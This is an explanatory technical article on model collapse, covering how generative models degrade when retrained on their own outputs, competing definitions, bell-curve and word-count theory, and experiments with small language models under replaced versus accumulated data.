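# Model collapse and self-confirming error in AI systems trained on their own outputs or predictions

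## How a model comes to learn from itself, and what "model collapse" means

Model collapse is the degradation of AI models that developers train, over successive rounds, on data that earlier models produced. The concern arose with models that generate text and images. Their output goes onto the web, where developers collect training data, so the next model learns partly from the last one. Similar loops occur elsewhere in machine learning, such as in image classifiers that learn from their own guesses and crime forecasts that help decide where the police look for crime. The worry in each case is that later training will treat an early mistake as evidence. This sometimes happens, but sometimes the loop is harmless or even improves the model, and much of the research is about when to expect each outcome.

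### Models, samples and tails

A distribution describes what can occur and how often. Suppose that 60% of a website's pet photographs show dogs, 39% cats and 1% ferrets. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a generative model as starting from examples of a distribution that nobody can see directly, learning its own approximation, and then producing new examples from that approximation. For a model trained on examples of these photographs, the website's mix of pets is the training distribution. The ferrets are in its tail, the part made up of rare things.

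Sampling means drawing an example at random according to the model's probabilities. A perfect model of the pet site would produce one ferret per hundred pictures on average, but more than a third of batches of a hundred would contain no ferret (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Language models work the same way with text. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "un" or "stand". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "the cat sat on the" it might give "mat" 30%, "sofa" 10% and "harpsichord" almost nothing. To write, the program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

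To test a model, researchers keep some real examples out of training and compute the model's average penalty on them, called the test loss. For a language model, the penalty is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

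### The loop

Developers train a first model on real data, which is recorded from people or the world. They sample from that model to produce synthetic data, then train the next model on a dataset that includes it. They repeat this process with each new model, and each round is called a generation.

Much depends on what else goes into the dataset. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as a mixture of a share α from the newest model, a share β from the previous generation's data and a share γ from the original source, which add up to 1. Setting α to 1 gives the "replace" regime, in which every generation learns only from the newest synthetic data. In the "accumulate" regime, each generation trains on the newest synthetic data and all the earlier data, both real and synthetic. If the batches are of equal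 size, the real data make up half of the second model's training set, a third of the third model's, and so on.

A model can train on its own predictions as well as on content it has generated. For example, a classifier can predict labels for unlabelled photographs and then train on those predictions, which researchers call pseudo-labels. The photographs are real, and only the labels are synthetic. The model can then fit its own wrong predictions, a problem known as confirmation bias.

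A model can also supply its own rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When nobody has the correct answers, developers can use a majority-vote reward, which rewards whichever answer the model gives most often.

A model's predictions can also change its training data even when the model generates none of it. If a forecast sends patrols to one district, the patrols record more crime there, and those records enter the next training set. Every record may be accurate, but the forecast has changed where the police looked for crime.

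Repeatedly feeding a finished model its own output without retraining it is different from training a model on that output. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly, noting that when the model's parameters are not updated, any drift in the text comes from how the fixed model transforms its input, and that variety may even increase.

### Agreement without truth

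A system with no outside information can still check whether its own answers agree with each other. This self-consistency is easy to measure and tempting to train on. A method from image recognition clearly shows the problem with training on it.

The method takes a photograph, makes two randomly altered versions ("views") of it, and passes both through the same network, which turns each into a list of numbers called a representation. The network is trained to make the two lists match, since two views of the same dog should get the same description. But a network can also achieve a perfect match by giving every image the same list, which then contains no information about any image. Researchers call this representation collapse.

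Chen and He (2020) observed this in practice in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. They trained two versions of such a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a loss whose best possible value is −1. In one version, the loss quickly reached −1, the spread of the outputs fell to zero, and a simple classifier built on the representations scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Chen and He checked the spread because a training run that fails in some other way can also score at chance. The other version scored 67.7%. It differed only in using stop-gradient, an operation that treats one of the two representations as a fixed target at each update, so that training adjusts the network only through the other.

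Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observed a slower form of this failure in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*. They trained networks to match each image's representation with the representation of its class label, and both representations could change during training. Mapping every image and label to the same vector gives a loss of exactly zero. On two standard image datasets, accuracy rose quickly and then declined, even on the training images, while the loss kept falling. When they added stop-gradient in the experiment on handwritten digits, accuracy settled at a high level, even though the loss stayed well above the tiny values it had reached before.

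Yao and colleagues point out that stop-gradient changes the path training takes but not the loss function, so the useless constant solution is still optimal. They also warn that collapse can still occur occasionally, especially in very long runs. *VICReg* (2021) addresses the problem more directly by adding terms to the loss that regulate the variance of the representations. Strictly speaking, this kind of collapse is not model collapse, because it happens within one training run rather than over successive generations. But it also shows that a model can score perfectly on a measure of agreement alone without having learned anything.

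### The definition in *Nature*

The best-known definition of model collapse comes from a *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who call it "a degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models", in which data generated by the models pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model starts to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variance. On the pet site, early collapse would mean that the ferrets disappear while the dogs and cats still look fine, and late collapse might mean that every picture shows nearly the same labrador.

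Three kinds of error drive the process in their account.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" identifies statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples, as the main type of error. If a batch of a hundred pictures contains no ferrets, a model trained only on that batch has no evidence that ferrets exist, and neither do later models trained only on its outputs. The error shrinks as the number of samples grows, but vanishes only with infinitely many.

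Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple for its subject, such as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps. No amount of data fixes this. On its own, this error enters only in the first generation, because the second-generation model fits a bell curve to data that already follow one.

Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for instance from the training algorithm's bias towards certain solutions or from the choice of objective. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

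The errors can compound, and using a more flexible model doesn't always reduce them, since it may fit either the true distribution or the noise more closely. Shumailov and colleagues support this account with a theorem about bell curves refitted to their own samples and an experiment on a small language model.

Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples, because model collapse can happen without anyone intending harm. They also distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill because training on a new task overwrites it.

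### Eight definitions and one result

So far this sounds like one phenomenon with one name. It isn't. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper subtitled *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, annotated 28 earlier publications by hand and found eight definitions in use, often unstated and sometimes several within one paper:

1. The test loss on real data rises catastrophically (few papers say how much that is).
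2. The test loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. The test loss grows without limit over the generations.
4. The variance of the outputs shrinks towards zero.
5. The scaling law changes, meaning that additional data no longer improve the model at the rate that real data would.
6. Whole clusters ("modes") of the real data vanish or blur into each other.
7. The tails of the real data vanish.
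8. The models produce things that the real distribution does not contain.

The first three concern average error and the fifth the value of more data. The rest concern the shape of the distribution.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out a small mathematical case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that shows most clearly how much the choice matters. In this case, a quantity *y* depends linearly on *d* inputs, plus random noise of variance σ². They fit a linear model to *T* data points, use it to generate new values of *y* at the same inputs with fresh noise of the same variance, then fit again and repeat. The first model's expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

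If each generation replaces the data, the *n*th model's error is *n* times the first model's, because every round adds new noise to the noise from earlier rounds. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² instead. The *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the dataset when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/*i* as much as it would under replacement, which becomes 1/*i*² when squared. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation. Under accumulation, the multiplier never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

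Nobody disputes the numbers, but whether the accumulating loop collapses depends on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error growing without limit, and by that definition the loop does not collapse. If any increase in error counts, the loop does collapse, since the model ends up as much as 64% worse. Schaeffer and colleagues count the accumulating loop as collapsing under two of the eight definitions (any increase and changed scaling law), and the replacing loop under those two plus catastrophic and unlimited growth.

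Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same result because they meant different things by "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on image generators in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it reported a collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids one.

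Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit as long as synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, which they think is what happens on the web. They do expect some loss of tails and modes, but say that nobody knows how much. They add that in the simplest model of the loop, the number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so with a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun.

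In their reply, *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) accept much of this but answer that most languages have far less text. They admit that they use two definitions themselves, and argue that under any definition communities with little data suffer first, because their language is in the tail and synthetic text outweighs a small stock sooner. The reasoning seems sound to the extent that models do lose the tails first. The direct evidence is thin. It consists of a preliminary test with GPT-2, an old and small language model, and the two languages most affected, Swedish and Polish, are not among those with the least writing online.

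### Four questions for any loop

Given all this, the bare question whether a system "collapses" is not very useful. Four narrower ones do more work.

Which part of the dataset can be wrong depends on what goes back into training, which may be outputs, guessed labels (pseudo-labels), rewards, or data that predictions have altered. For example, a wrong pseudo-label doesn't change the photograph it is attached to, whereas a generated photograph can be wrong in every pixel.

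Developers rarely retrain a model on everything it can produce. Xie and Hu note that common settings for generating text, such as a low "temperature", which favours the most likely tokens, remove rare material from the synthetic data before retraining starts. A majority vote keeps the answers the model gives most often. A verifier, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker, keeps only outputs that pass a test of correctness, which may make the same loop behave quite differently.

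An outside signal is anything in the loop that carries information about the truth and does not come from the model. It can be real data, a verifier or a measured outcome, and it need not be large. In the accumulating regression, the only outside signal is the first batch of data. The error stays bounded even though that batch's share of the data falls towards zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the average loss over all real data, from tail risk, the average loss over rare cases only. Suppose that 1% of a test set is in a rare dialect. If a new model's loss on the dialect rises from 4 to 8 (a perplexity increase from about 55 to nearly 3,000) while its loss on everything else falls from 3.00 to 2.95, the overall average still improves, from 3.01 to 3.00. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) likewise explains that, because the most common material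 dominates the average, perplexity can hold steady while the range of a model's outputs narrows. A measure of diversity can also miss errors. In the regression with replaced data, the fresh noise keeps the outputs as spread out as before while the fitted line drifts away from the true one.

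## A bell curve fitted again and again to its own samples

The simplest version of the loop needs only a table of word counts. Each round counts how often each word occurs in a corpus of *M* words, then creates a new corpus of *M* words by drawing each one at random according to those counts. The new corpus replaces the old one, and the process repeats. This is the replace regime with a model that fits its data perfectly, so only sampling error can degrade the corpus.

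### Losing a word

If a word occurs *k* times, a single draw misses it with probability 1 − *k*/*M*, and all *M* draws miss it with probability (1 − *k*/*M*)^*M*. In a large corpus this is very close to e^(−*k*), which is 37% for a word that occurs once, 5% for one that occurs three times and about 1 in 22,000 for one that occurs ten times.

A word that is absent from one corpus gets a probability of zero and, like the missing ferrets on the pet site, never returns, so the vocabulary can only shrink. While two or more words remain, there is always some chance that the next corpus will contain only one of them, and a corpus of one repeated word is the only state the loop can never leave. Shumailov and colleagues show that the loop is certain to end in that state, and that each word's chance of being the last one equals its share of the original corpus. On the pet site, the loop would end with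 only dogs 60% of the time, only cats 39% and only ferrets 1%.

That ending can take many generations to arrive. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a word with λ occurrences in the original corpus survives *k* generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*), so the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred. The recursion behind their bound, which is more exact, gives a word that starts with one occurrence about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, and a word that starts with ten about an 82% chance. They also ran the loop on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with a million words per generation. Their bounds stayed close to the measured vocabulary even for models the theory doesn't cover, which predict each word from the words just before it.

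### The Gaussian theorem

A bell curve, or Gaussian, is determined by its mean and its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Shumailov and colleagues consider a loop in which each generation draws a fixed number of samples from the current curve, estimates the mean and variance from them, and uses those estimates to define the next curve. The original data must have some spread but need not follow a bell curve. The estimates must be unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions.

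Under these assumptions, the theorem has two conclusions. The variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. And the expected squared distance between the current curve and the original distribution grows without limit. (The distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two bell curves, its square is the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the standard deviations.)

Suppose each generation has 100 samples. The new variance is the old one times a random factor that averages exactly 1 but typically misses it by about 14%. The mean also moves, typically by a tenth of the current standard deviation. Working this through gives the following figures, in units of the original curve:

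| Generations | Typical (median) standard deviation | Range holding about two-thirds of runs | Average variance | Average squared shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.76 to 1.19 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.29 to 1.23 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.0007 to 0.06 | 1 | 10 |

After 100 generations, the mean has moved by about one original standard deviation, and the typical curve is 40% narrower. The narrowing reduces the tails most. Events more than three original standard deviations from the mean make up about 1 in 370 draws from the original curve. If the standard deviation fell to 0.6 and the mean stayed the same, they would make up fewer than one in a million. This loss of the tails is early collapse, and the row for 1,000 generations shows late collapse.

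### The average run and the typical run

The average variance across runs never changes, but the variance in a typical run shrinks toward zero, because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. These factors average 1, but if the variance rises by 14% in one generation and falls by 14% in the next, it ends up at 1.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.98 of where it began. The typical run therefore loses about 2% of its variance every two generations, or about 1% per generation.

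A few runs in which the curve widens enormously make up the difference. After 100 generations, about a quarter of runs have a wider curve than they started with. After 1,000, half of the average variance comes from about four runs in a million, in which the standard deviation has grown more than 150-fold. A simulation of ten thousand runs would almost certainly miss these rare runs and give an average variance far below the true value.

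The same thing happens on the pet site, without any multiplication. Every run ends with a single kind of animal, but the average over many runs is still 60% dogs, 39% cats and 1% ferrets.

The expected distance in the theorem goes to infinity because the average squared shift of the mean grows by 0.01 every generation. But in any one run the steps shrink along with the standard deviation, and Suresh and colleagues prove that the mean settles at some finite value. A typical run therefore ends as a spike roughly one original standard deviation from the true mean. Shumailov and colleagues describe the approximation as diverging "arbitrarily far" from the original, which is true of the average over runs but false of nearly every individual run.

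This is one reason definitions of collapse differ. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it by expected error, which is convenient because the contributions of successive generations simply add up. Suresh and colleagues instead ask whether a parameter goes to zero (or to a few trivial values) in an individual run. The individual run seems the better guide for someone worried about the web, since there is only one web. A person watching a single run of the bell curve would probably see neither the lack of any problem implied by the average variance nor the unlimited error implied by the average distance.

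Whether the average variance stays constant also depends on the estimator. Many programs compute the variance by dividing by *n*, the number of samples, instead of *n* − 1, as the unbiased formula does. With 100 samples per generation, this lowers the average variance by 1% each generation, leaving about 37% of the original after 100 generations.

### How fast the curve narrows

Suresh and colleagues prove that after *k* generations of *n* samples each, the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε is at most (σ₀/ε) × e^(−*k*/(4*n* − 1)), where σ₀ is the original standard deviation. With 100 samples per generation, the bound guarantees that at least 95% of runs will be below a tenth of the original standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. The true figure is closer to 1,300, and the median run reaches that level after about 450. They leave closing the gap between the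 bound and the true rate as an open problem. They also prove a similar rate for a curve with two humps, using an approximate fitting method.

All these times grow in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With a million samples, the typical curve takes about a million generations to narrow to 60% of its original width. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are plentiful and the estimator is close to optimal.

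A loop can also avoid collapse if its sample size grows quickly enough. Random errors from successive generations add up to a finite total if the sample size grows even slightly faster than the generation number *t*. Bias requires faster growth. In an example in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), every fit has a small systematic error of one over the square root of its sample size. The estimate stays near the truth if the sample size grows in proportion to *t*^2.5, but not if it grows in proportion to *t*^1.5, because the biases all point the same way and never cancel.

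### One real data point per round

In the cases so far, nothing from outside enters the loop after the first generation. *Lost in Retraining*, a 2025 preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, examines how little outside input it takes to change the outcome. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper in 2026, with Di Sarra as a fourth author. It studies exponential families, in which a short list of averages completely determines each distribution. These include the bell curve and many standard models of counts and of yes-or-no outcomes.

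One of their examples is a toy model of a magnet, a set of *N* arrows that each point up or down. Its one parameter sets how strongly the arrows favour one direction. If each generation learns only from *M* samples of the previous one, the loop ends with every arrow up or every arrow down. But when they added a single outside data point to the 50 synthetic ones in each generation, the model didn't collapse in a simulation of ten million generations.

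The one outside point works even when *M* is enormous, because a larger *M* also makes the random drift smaller. In each generation, the drift adds variance in proportion to 1/*M*, and the outside point pulls the estimate back by about 1/*M* of its distance from the truth. The balance between them therefore doesn't depend on *M*.

The estimate is not accurate, though. Jangjoo and colleagues derive the exact long-run behaviour for the Poisson distribution, a standard model of counts such as letters arriving per day. With a true mean of 4 and one real observation per round, their formula shows that the estimate varies around 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, however many synthetic points there are. Averaging two real observations, without the loop, would be just as accurate.

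King's College London's announcement of the result, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), claims that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". This goes further than the preprint, where Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect depends on the model, any prior and the source of the outside data. Readers of the announcement could also easily miss that the point has to be added at every round. A single real point added only once would soon lose its influence.

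Another remedy in the announcement is a prior belief, a preference for certain parameter values that the developer builds into the fitting. (Regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values, works the same way.) Marsili likewise says that such methods can prevent collapse in Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, an article for the Trieste physics institute ICTP with the same title as the paper. They do in the arrow model, but in the Poisson example the prior that Jangjoo and colleagues chose fails, and the estimate still falls to zero unless real data come in. Even where a prior works without real data, the long-run distribution of the parameters depends only on the prior, so the outputs stay varied but no longer reflect the data the loop started from.

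### Real data as a vanishing share

Old material on the web mostly stays available, and people keep adding new writing, though perhaps as a shrinking share of the total. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a bell curve under these conditions. The loop starts with a batch of real data and keeps every batch. Each later batch mixes real samples with samples from the current curve, and the fit treats all the samples alike.

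They find that whether the fitted curve converges to the true one depends on what fraction of the whole pool is new real samples in each round. The curve converges if these fractions add up to infinity, and otherwise it doesn't.

If fresh real data make up a fraction *s* of the pool in a given round, that round multiplies the expected gap between the estimated and true means by 1 − *s*. Because these factors compound over rounds, the expected gap approaches zero only if the sum of the fractions grows without bound.

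With batches of equal size, the batch added at round *t* makes up about 1/*t* of the pool. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has an infinite sum, and multiplying every term by 0.01 doesn't change that. So any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%. The share can also fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/log *t* works (about 11% real data at round 10,000), but 1/√*t* (1% at the same round) falls too fast.

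The error stays bounded even if the criterion fails. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, with no new real data at all, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice that of the first real batch. In their simulation, which began with 20 real samples and added 10 synthetic ones per round, the error rose by 74% and levelled off. The error in the previous section's accumulating regression was similarly bounded.

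Convergence can be very slow, however. When less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the size of the pool, just as it would with purely real data. Above one half, the error falls as a smaller power of 1/*N*. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. Including one real point in every batch of a hundred therefore meets the criterion, but convergence is too slow to be useful in practice.

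Whether a loop collapses also depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues had already pointed out that a constant share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to avoid collapse. Others disagree, holding that collapse persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. At 90% synthetic data, Turgeman and Tirer's loop eventually reaches the truth, so its error doesn't grow without limit. But it improves with more data far more slowly than it would with real data, which counts as collapse under the definition based on scaling laws.

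The slowness also makes it useful to tell real samples from synthetic ones. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that when the pool holds a million samples and 90% to 95% of each batch is synthetic, the pooled estimate is only as good as one made from about a thousandth of the pool's real samples. Perfect detection of the synthetic samples would make the estimate as good as one made from all the real samples.

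### From bell curves to neural networks

All these results assume a model of the right form and a nearly ideal fitting procedure. The theorem for vanishing real data requires Gaussian data and a simple pooled mean and covariance. Jangjoo and colleagues assume far more samples than parameters, and say that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. According to King's College London, they have similar findings for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but tests on larger networks are still to come.

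A word lost from a word-count model never returns, because the model gives unseen words a probability of exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word can in principle return. Shumailov and colleagues reply that computers store parameters with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of states and will eventually get stuck in one that always produces the same output, if its design permits such a state. However, their argument gives no useful estimate of how long that would take.

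A method that works well on real data can still collapse when trained on its own outputs. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. They prove that, under standard assumptions, it avoids collapse when data accumulates across rounds and the number of samples grows slowly with the number of rounds, even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also construct cases outside those assumptions, which they acknowledge are artificial, where the method would find the truth given enough real data but collapses arbitrarily quickly on synthetic data. It is unclear which of these results describes a given neural network.

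Turgeman and Tirer tested a small image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. When the new batches contained any real data, image quality stayed better than at the start. But when a large share of the data was synthetic, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that the simple model and training method may be the cause.

A more direct way to bridge the gap is to measure what a network does with its data, as Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) do in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. The number of rare examples that enter each training set follows an exact law of chance, much like the word counts. No such law describes how a network responds to that number, so they trained networks for a single generation at many different counts and recorded the results. They then combined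 that law with these measurements to forecast the risk of losing the core of a rare group over six generations. For nine of ten small generators, the forecasts were off by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour drifted from one generation to the next, they were off by 16.

Their experiment with pictures of clothing also showed a loss that counting the bags would miss. After six rounds, with random disturbances added to some of the synthetic data, a classifier labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

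## Small language models retrained on their own text

A language model has millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can work out on paper how its errors will build up over the generations. Researchers have to retrain the model repeatedly and measure the results. Shumailov and colleagues did this in their *Nature* paper and found that a small model got worse when retrained on its own text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the damage comes from throwing the original text away. The two sets of results are compatible, and much of the later work is about how widely Gerstgrasser and colleagues' explanation applies.

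### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model that Meta had already trained on a large body of general text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-2. They then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which together were the same size as the original dataset. They repeated this cycle to at least generation 9, and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

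The models generated their continuations with five-way beam search. At each step, rather than drawing one token at random, the program extends the five most probable partial continuations by a token and keeps the five most probable results. At the end, it outputs the most probable text it has found.

OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on WikiText-2 before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on the real text lowered it to 34. For the loop that kept no original text, with five passes over the data, Shumailov and colleagues report losing some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The natural reading is that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, but the main text doesn't explain why it would start at 20 instead of 34. If the phrase instead means that the models lost between 20 and 28 points, their perplexity ended up between 54 and 62. On either reading, the later models still predicted real Wikipedia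 text far better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

A second version included a random 10% of the original data in each new generation's training set, and performance degraded only slightly. The main text gives no figure for the decline. This version also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping some original data.

They also used the first model, which had trained on real data, to score how probable the later models' text was. Over the generations, a growing share of the text scored as highly probable, which is consistent with a loss of tails. But the later models also introduced new errors, writing some text so improbable that the first model would practically never have produced it.

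The paper's sample output begins with a passage about who designed medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued it with an account of revival architecture, including an 18th-century church said to date from the late 19th century. Generation 1 placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By generation 5 the continuation was a list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails, of which the first two kinds exist. This is a single example, and the generation 0 text was already muddled.

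A list of jackrabbits in the generated text suggests that repetition could be a simpler explanation for the decline. Text generators often repeat a phrase, and a model trained on repetitive text will learn to repeat. To test this, Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. The later models did even worse, with about double the original perplexity, so the decline doesn't depend on repeated phrases. But the penalty also distorts the text by forcing the model to pick less suitable words, so the test can't show what would have happened with ordinary sampling.

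### How much the design contributed

Beam search probably sped up the decline a lot. In the word-count loop, a rare word disappears because no sample happened to contain it, whereas beam search drops rare words by design. If a model gives "mat" 30% and "sofa" 10%, random sampling produces about one sofa for every three mats, while beam search will usually produce only mats. Even a perfect model of Wikipedia would therefore generate less varied text for its successor to train on. Shumailov and colleagues write that a model with zero error would reproduce the original dataset, but that could be true only if every block had exactly one possible continuation.

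Discarding the original text also makes collapse more likely, and it doesn't reflect the web, where existing text such as Wikipedia remains available after a new model is released.

Model size matters less than one might expect. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily replicate their results with larger models trained from scratch, but decided against it because of the carbon emissions. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) later fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. The loss on real data rose for all three model sizes when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to that data.

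Some choices in the *Nature* experiment work against collapse. Each block of synthetic text was a continuation of a real block, so real writing still influenced the data even in the version that included no original text in training. The later generations also started from the model that had done best on real data. Shumailov and colleagues say that collapse could be more pronounced in practice for this reason.

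### Keeping the original stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the "real" data are themselves synthetic. The experiment is still valid because it tests whether later models still match the source that the first one learned from. But such simple stories probably have thinner tails than web text, so later models have less rare material to lose.

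The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12 million, 42 million and about 125 million. Each generation started from an untrained network and usually made one pass over its data. The trained model then generated a set of stories as large as TinyStories, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it to train the next generation.

Most runs used a temperature of 1.0, which is plain sampling from the model's probabilities. One series used 0.3, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results, turning odds of 3 to 1 into about 39 to 1.

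The table gives the loss on held-out stories. In the last column, the new synthetic dataset replaces the earlier data but is as large as the accumulated dataset would be.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulated | Generation 4, replaced | Generation 10, replaced | Generation 4, equally large but all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 | – |
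| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 | 2.91 |
| The same, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Llama 2, about 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

With replaced data, the loss rose in every series. For the small GPT-2 at temperature 1.0, perplexity rose from about 6 to 11 by the fourth generation and 18 by the tenth. At temperature 0.3, it reached about 340 by the fourth generation and 19,000 by the tenth. This is good evidence that how the text is generated matters a great deal when the training set contains nothing else, although a low temperature isn't the same as beam search.

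Plain sampling and beam search also led to different failures. Plain sampling sometimes draws a very unlikely token, and the next model trains on the resulting text, which adds noise. By the eighth generation with replaced data, the largest Llama 2 model was producing non-words such as "possibilitant" and "lovedk". Beam search instead produced long, repetitive lists.

With accumulated data, the loss ended slightly lower than it began at both temperatures. The models seem to have needed more training, and one pass over the accumulated dataset provides four times as much by generation 4 because the dataset is four times as large. The lower loss therefore isn't evidence that the synthetic stories taught the models something new. With a fifth of the stories, one pass gave a loss of 2.56 and three passes gave 1.99. Adding three batches of synthetic stories and making one pass over everything reduced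 the loss less, to 2.28.

The last column separates the effect of size from the effect of keeping old data. For the small GPT-2, quadrupling the synthetic dataset reduced the loss from 2.39 to 2.18, about a third of the way to the 1.74 reached by accumulating data. The rest of the gap comes from the content of the accumulated data, which includes the original stories and earlier synthetic batches that are closer to the originals than the latest batch is.

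### Why the error stays bounded

The same pattern appears in the regression example from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, where the error grows *n*-fold under replacement and at most π²/6-fold under accumulation. To see why, let *w* be the true coefficients, *X* the *T* × *d* matrix of inputs, and *E*ᵢ the noise in the *i*th batch. Least squares estimates the coefficients by multiplying the observed values of *y* by *A* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ. Since *AX* is the identity matrix, fitting data without noise would recover exactly the coefficients that produced them.

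The first batch is *Xw* + *E*₁, so the first fit is *w* + *AE*₁. The second batch comes from that fit plus new noise. Fitting it alone gives *w* + *AE*₁ + *AE*₂. If data are replaced, the *n*th fit is therefore

*w* + *A*(*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₙ).

When the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, each noise term contributes an expected squared error of σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). The terms are independent, so their contributions add up to *n* times that amount.

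Now suppose the data accumulate. Every batch uses the same inputs, so the fit to the whole pool is just the average of the fits to the separate batches. After *n* batches this average is ŵₙ. The next batch on its own would give ŵₙ + *AE*ₙ₊₁, and it makes up one part in *n* + 1 of the new pool. The new fit is

ŵₙ₊₁ = ŵₙ + *AE*ₙ₊₁/(*n* + 1).

The *i*th noise term therefore has weight 1/*i*, and the multiplier is the sum of the squared weights, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

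With σ² = 1, *d* = 10 and *T* = 111, the first model's error is 10/100 = 0.1. After 20 generations, the error is 2.0 with replaced data, twice the variance of the noise. With accumulated data it is 0.16, and it can never go above 0.165.

The equally large but wholly synthetic datasets fall in between. Generation *i* trains on *i* times as many points, all from the latest model, so the noise it adds is scaled by 1/*i* instead of 1/*i*². The multiplier becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which makes the error 0.36 after 20 generations. This sum grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *n*, so the extra synthetic data slows the decline, but the error still grows without limit.

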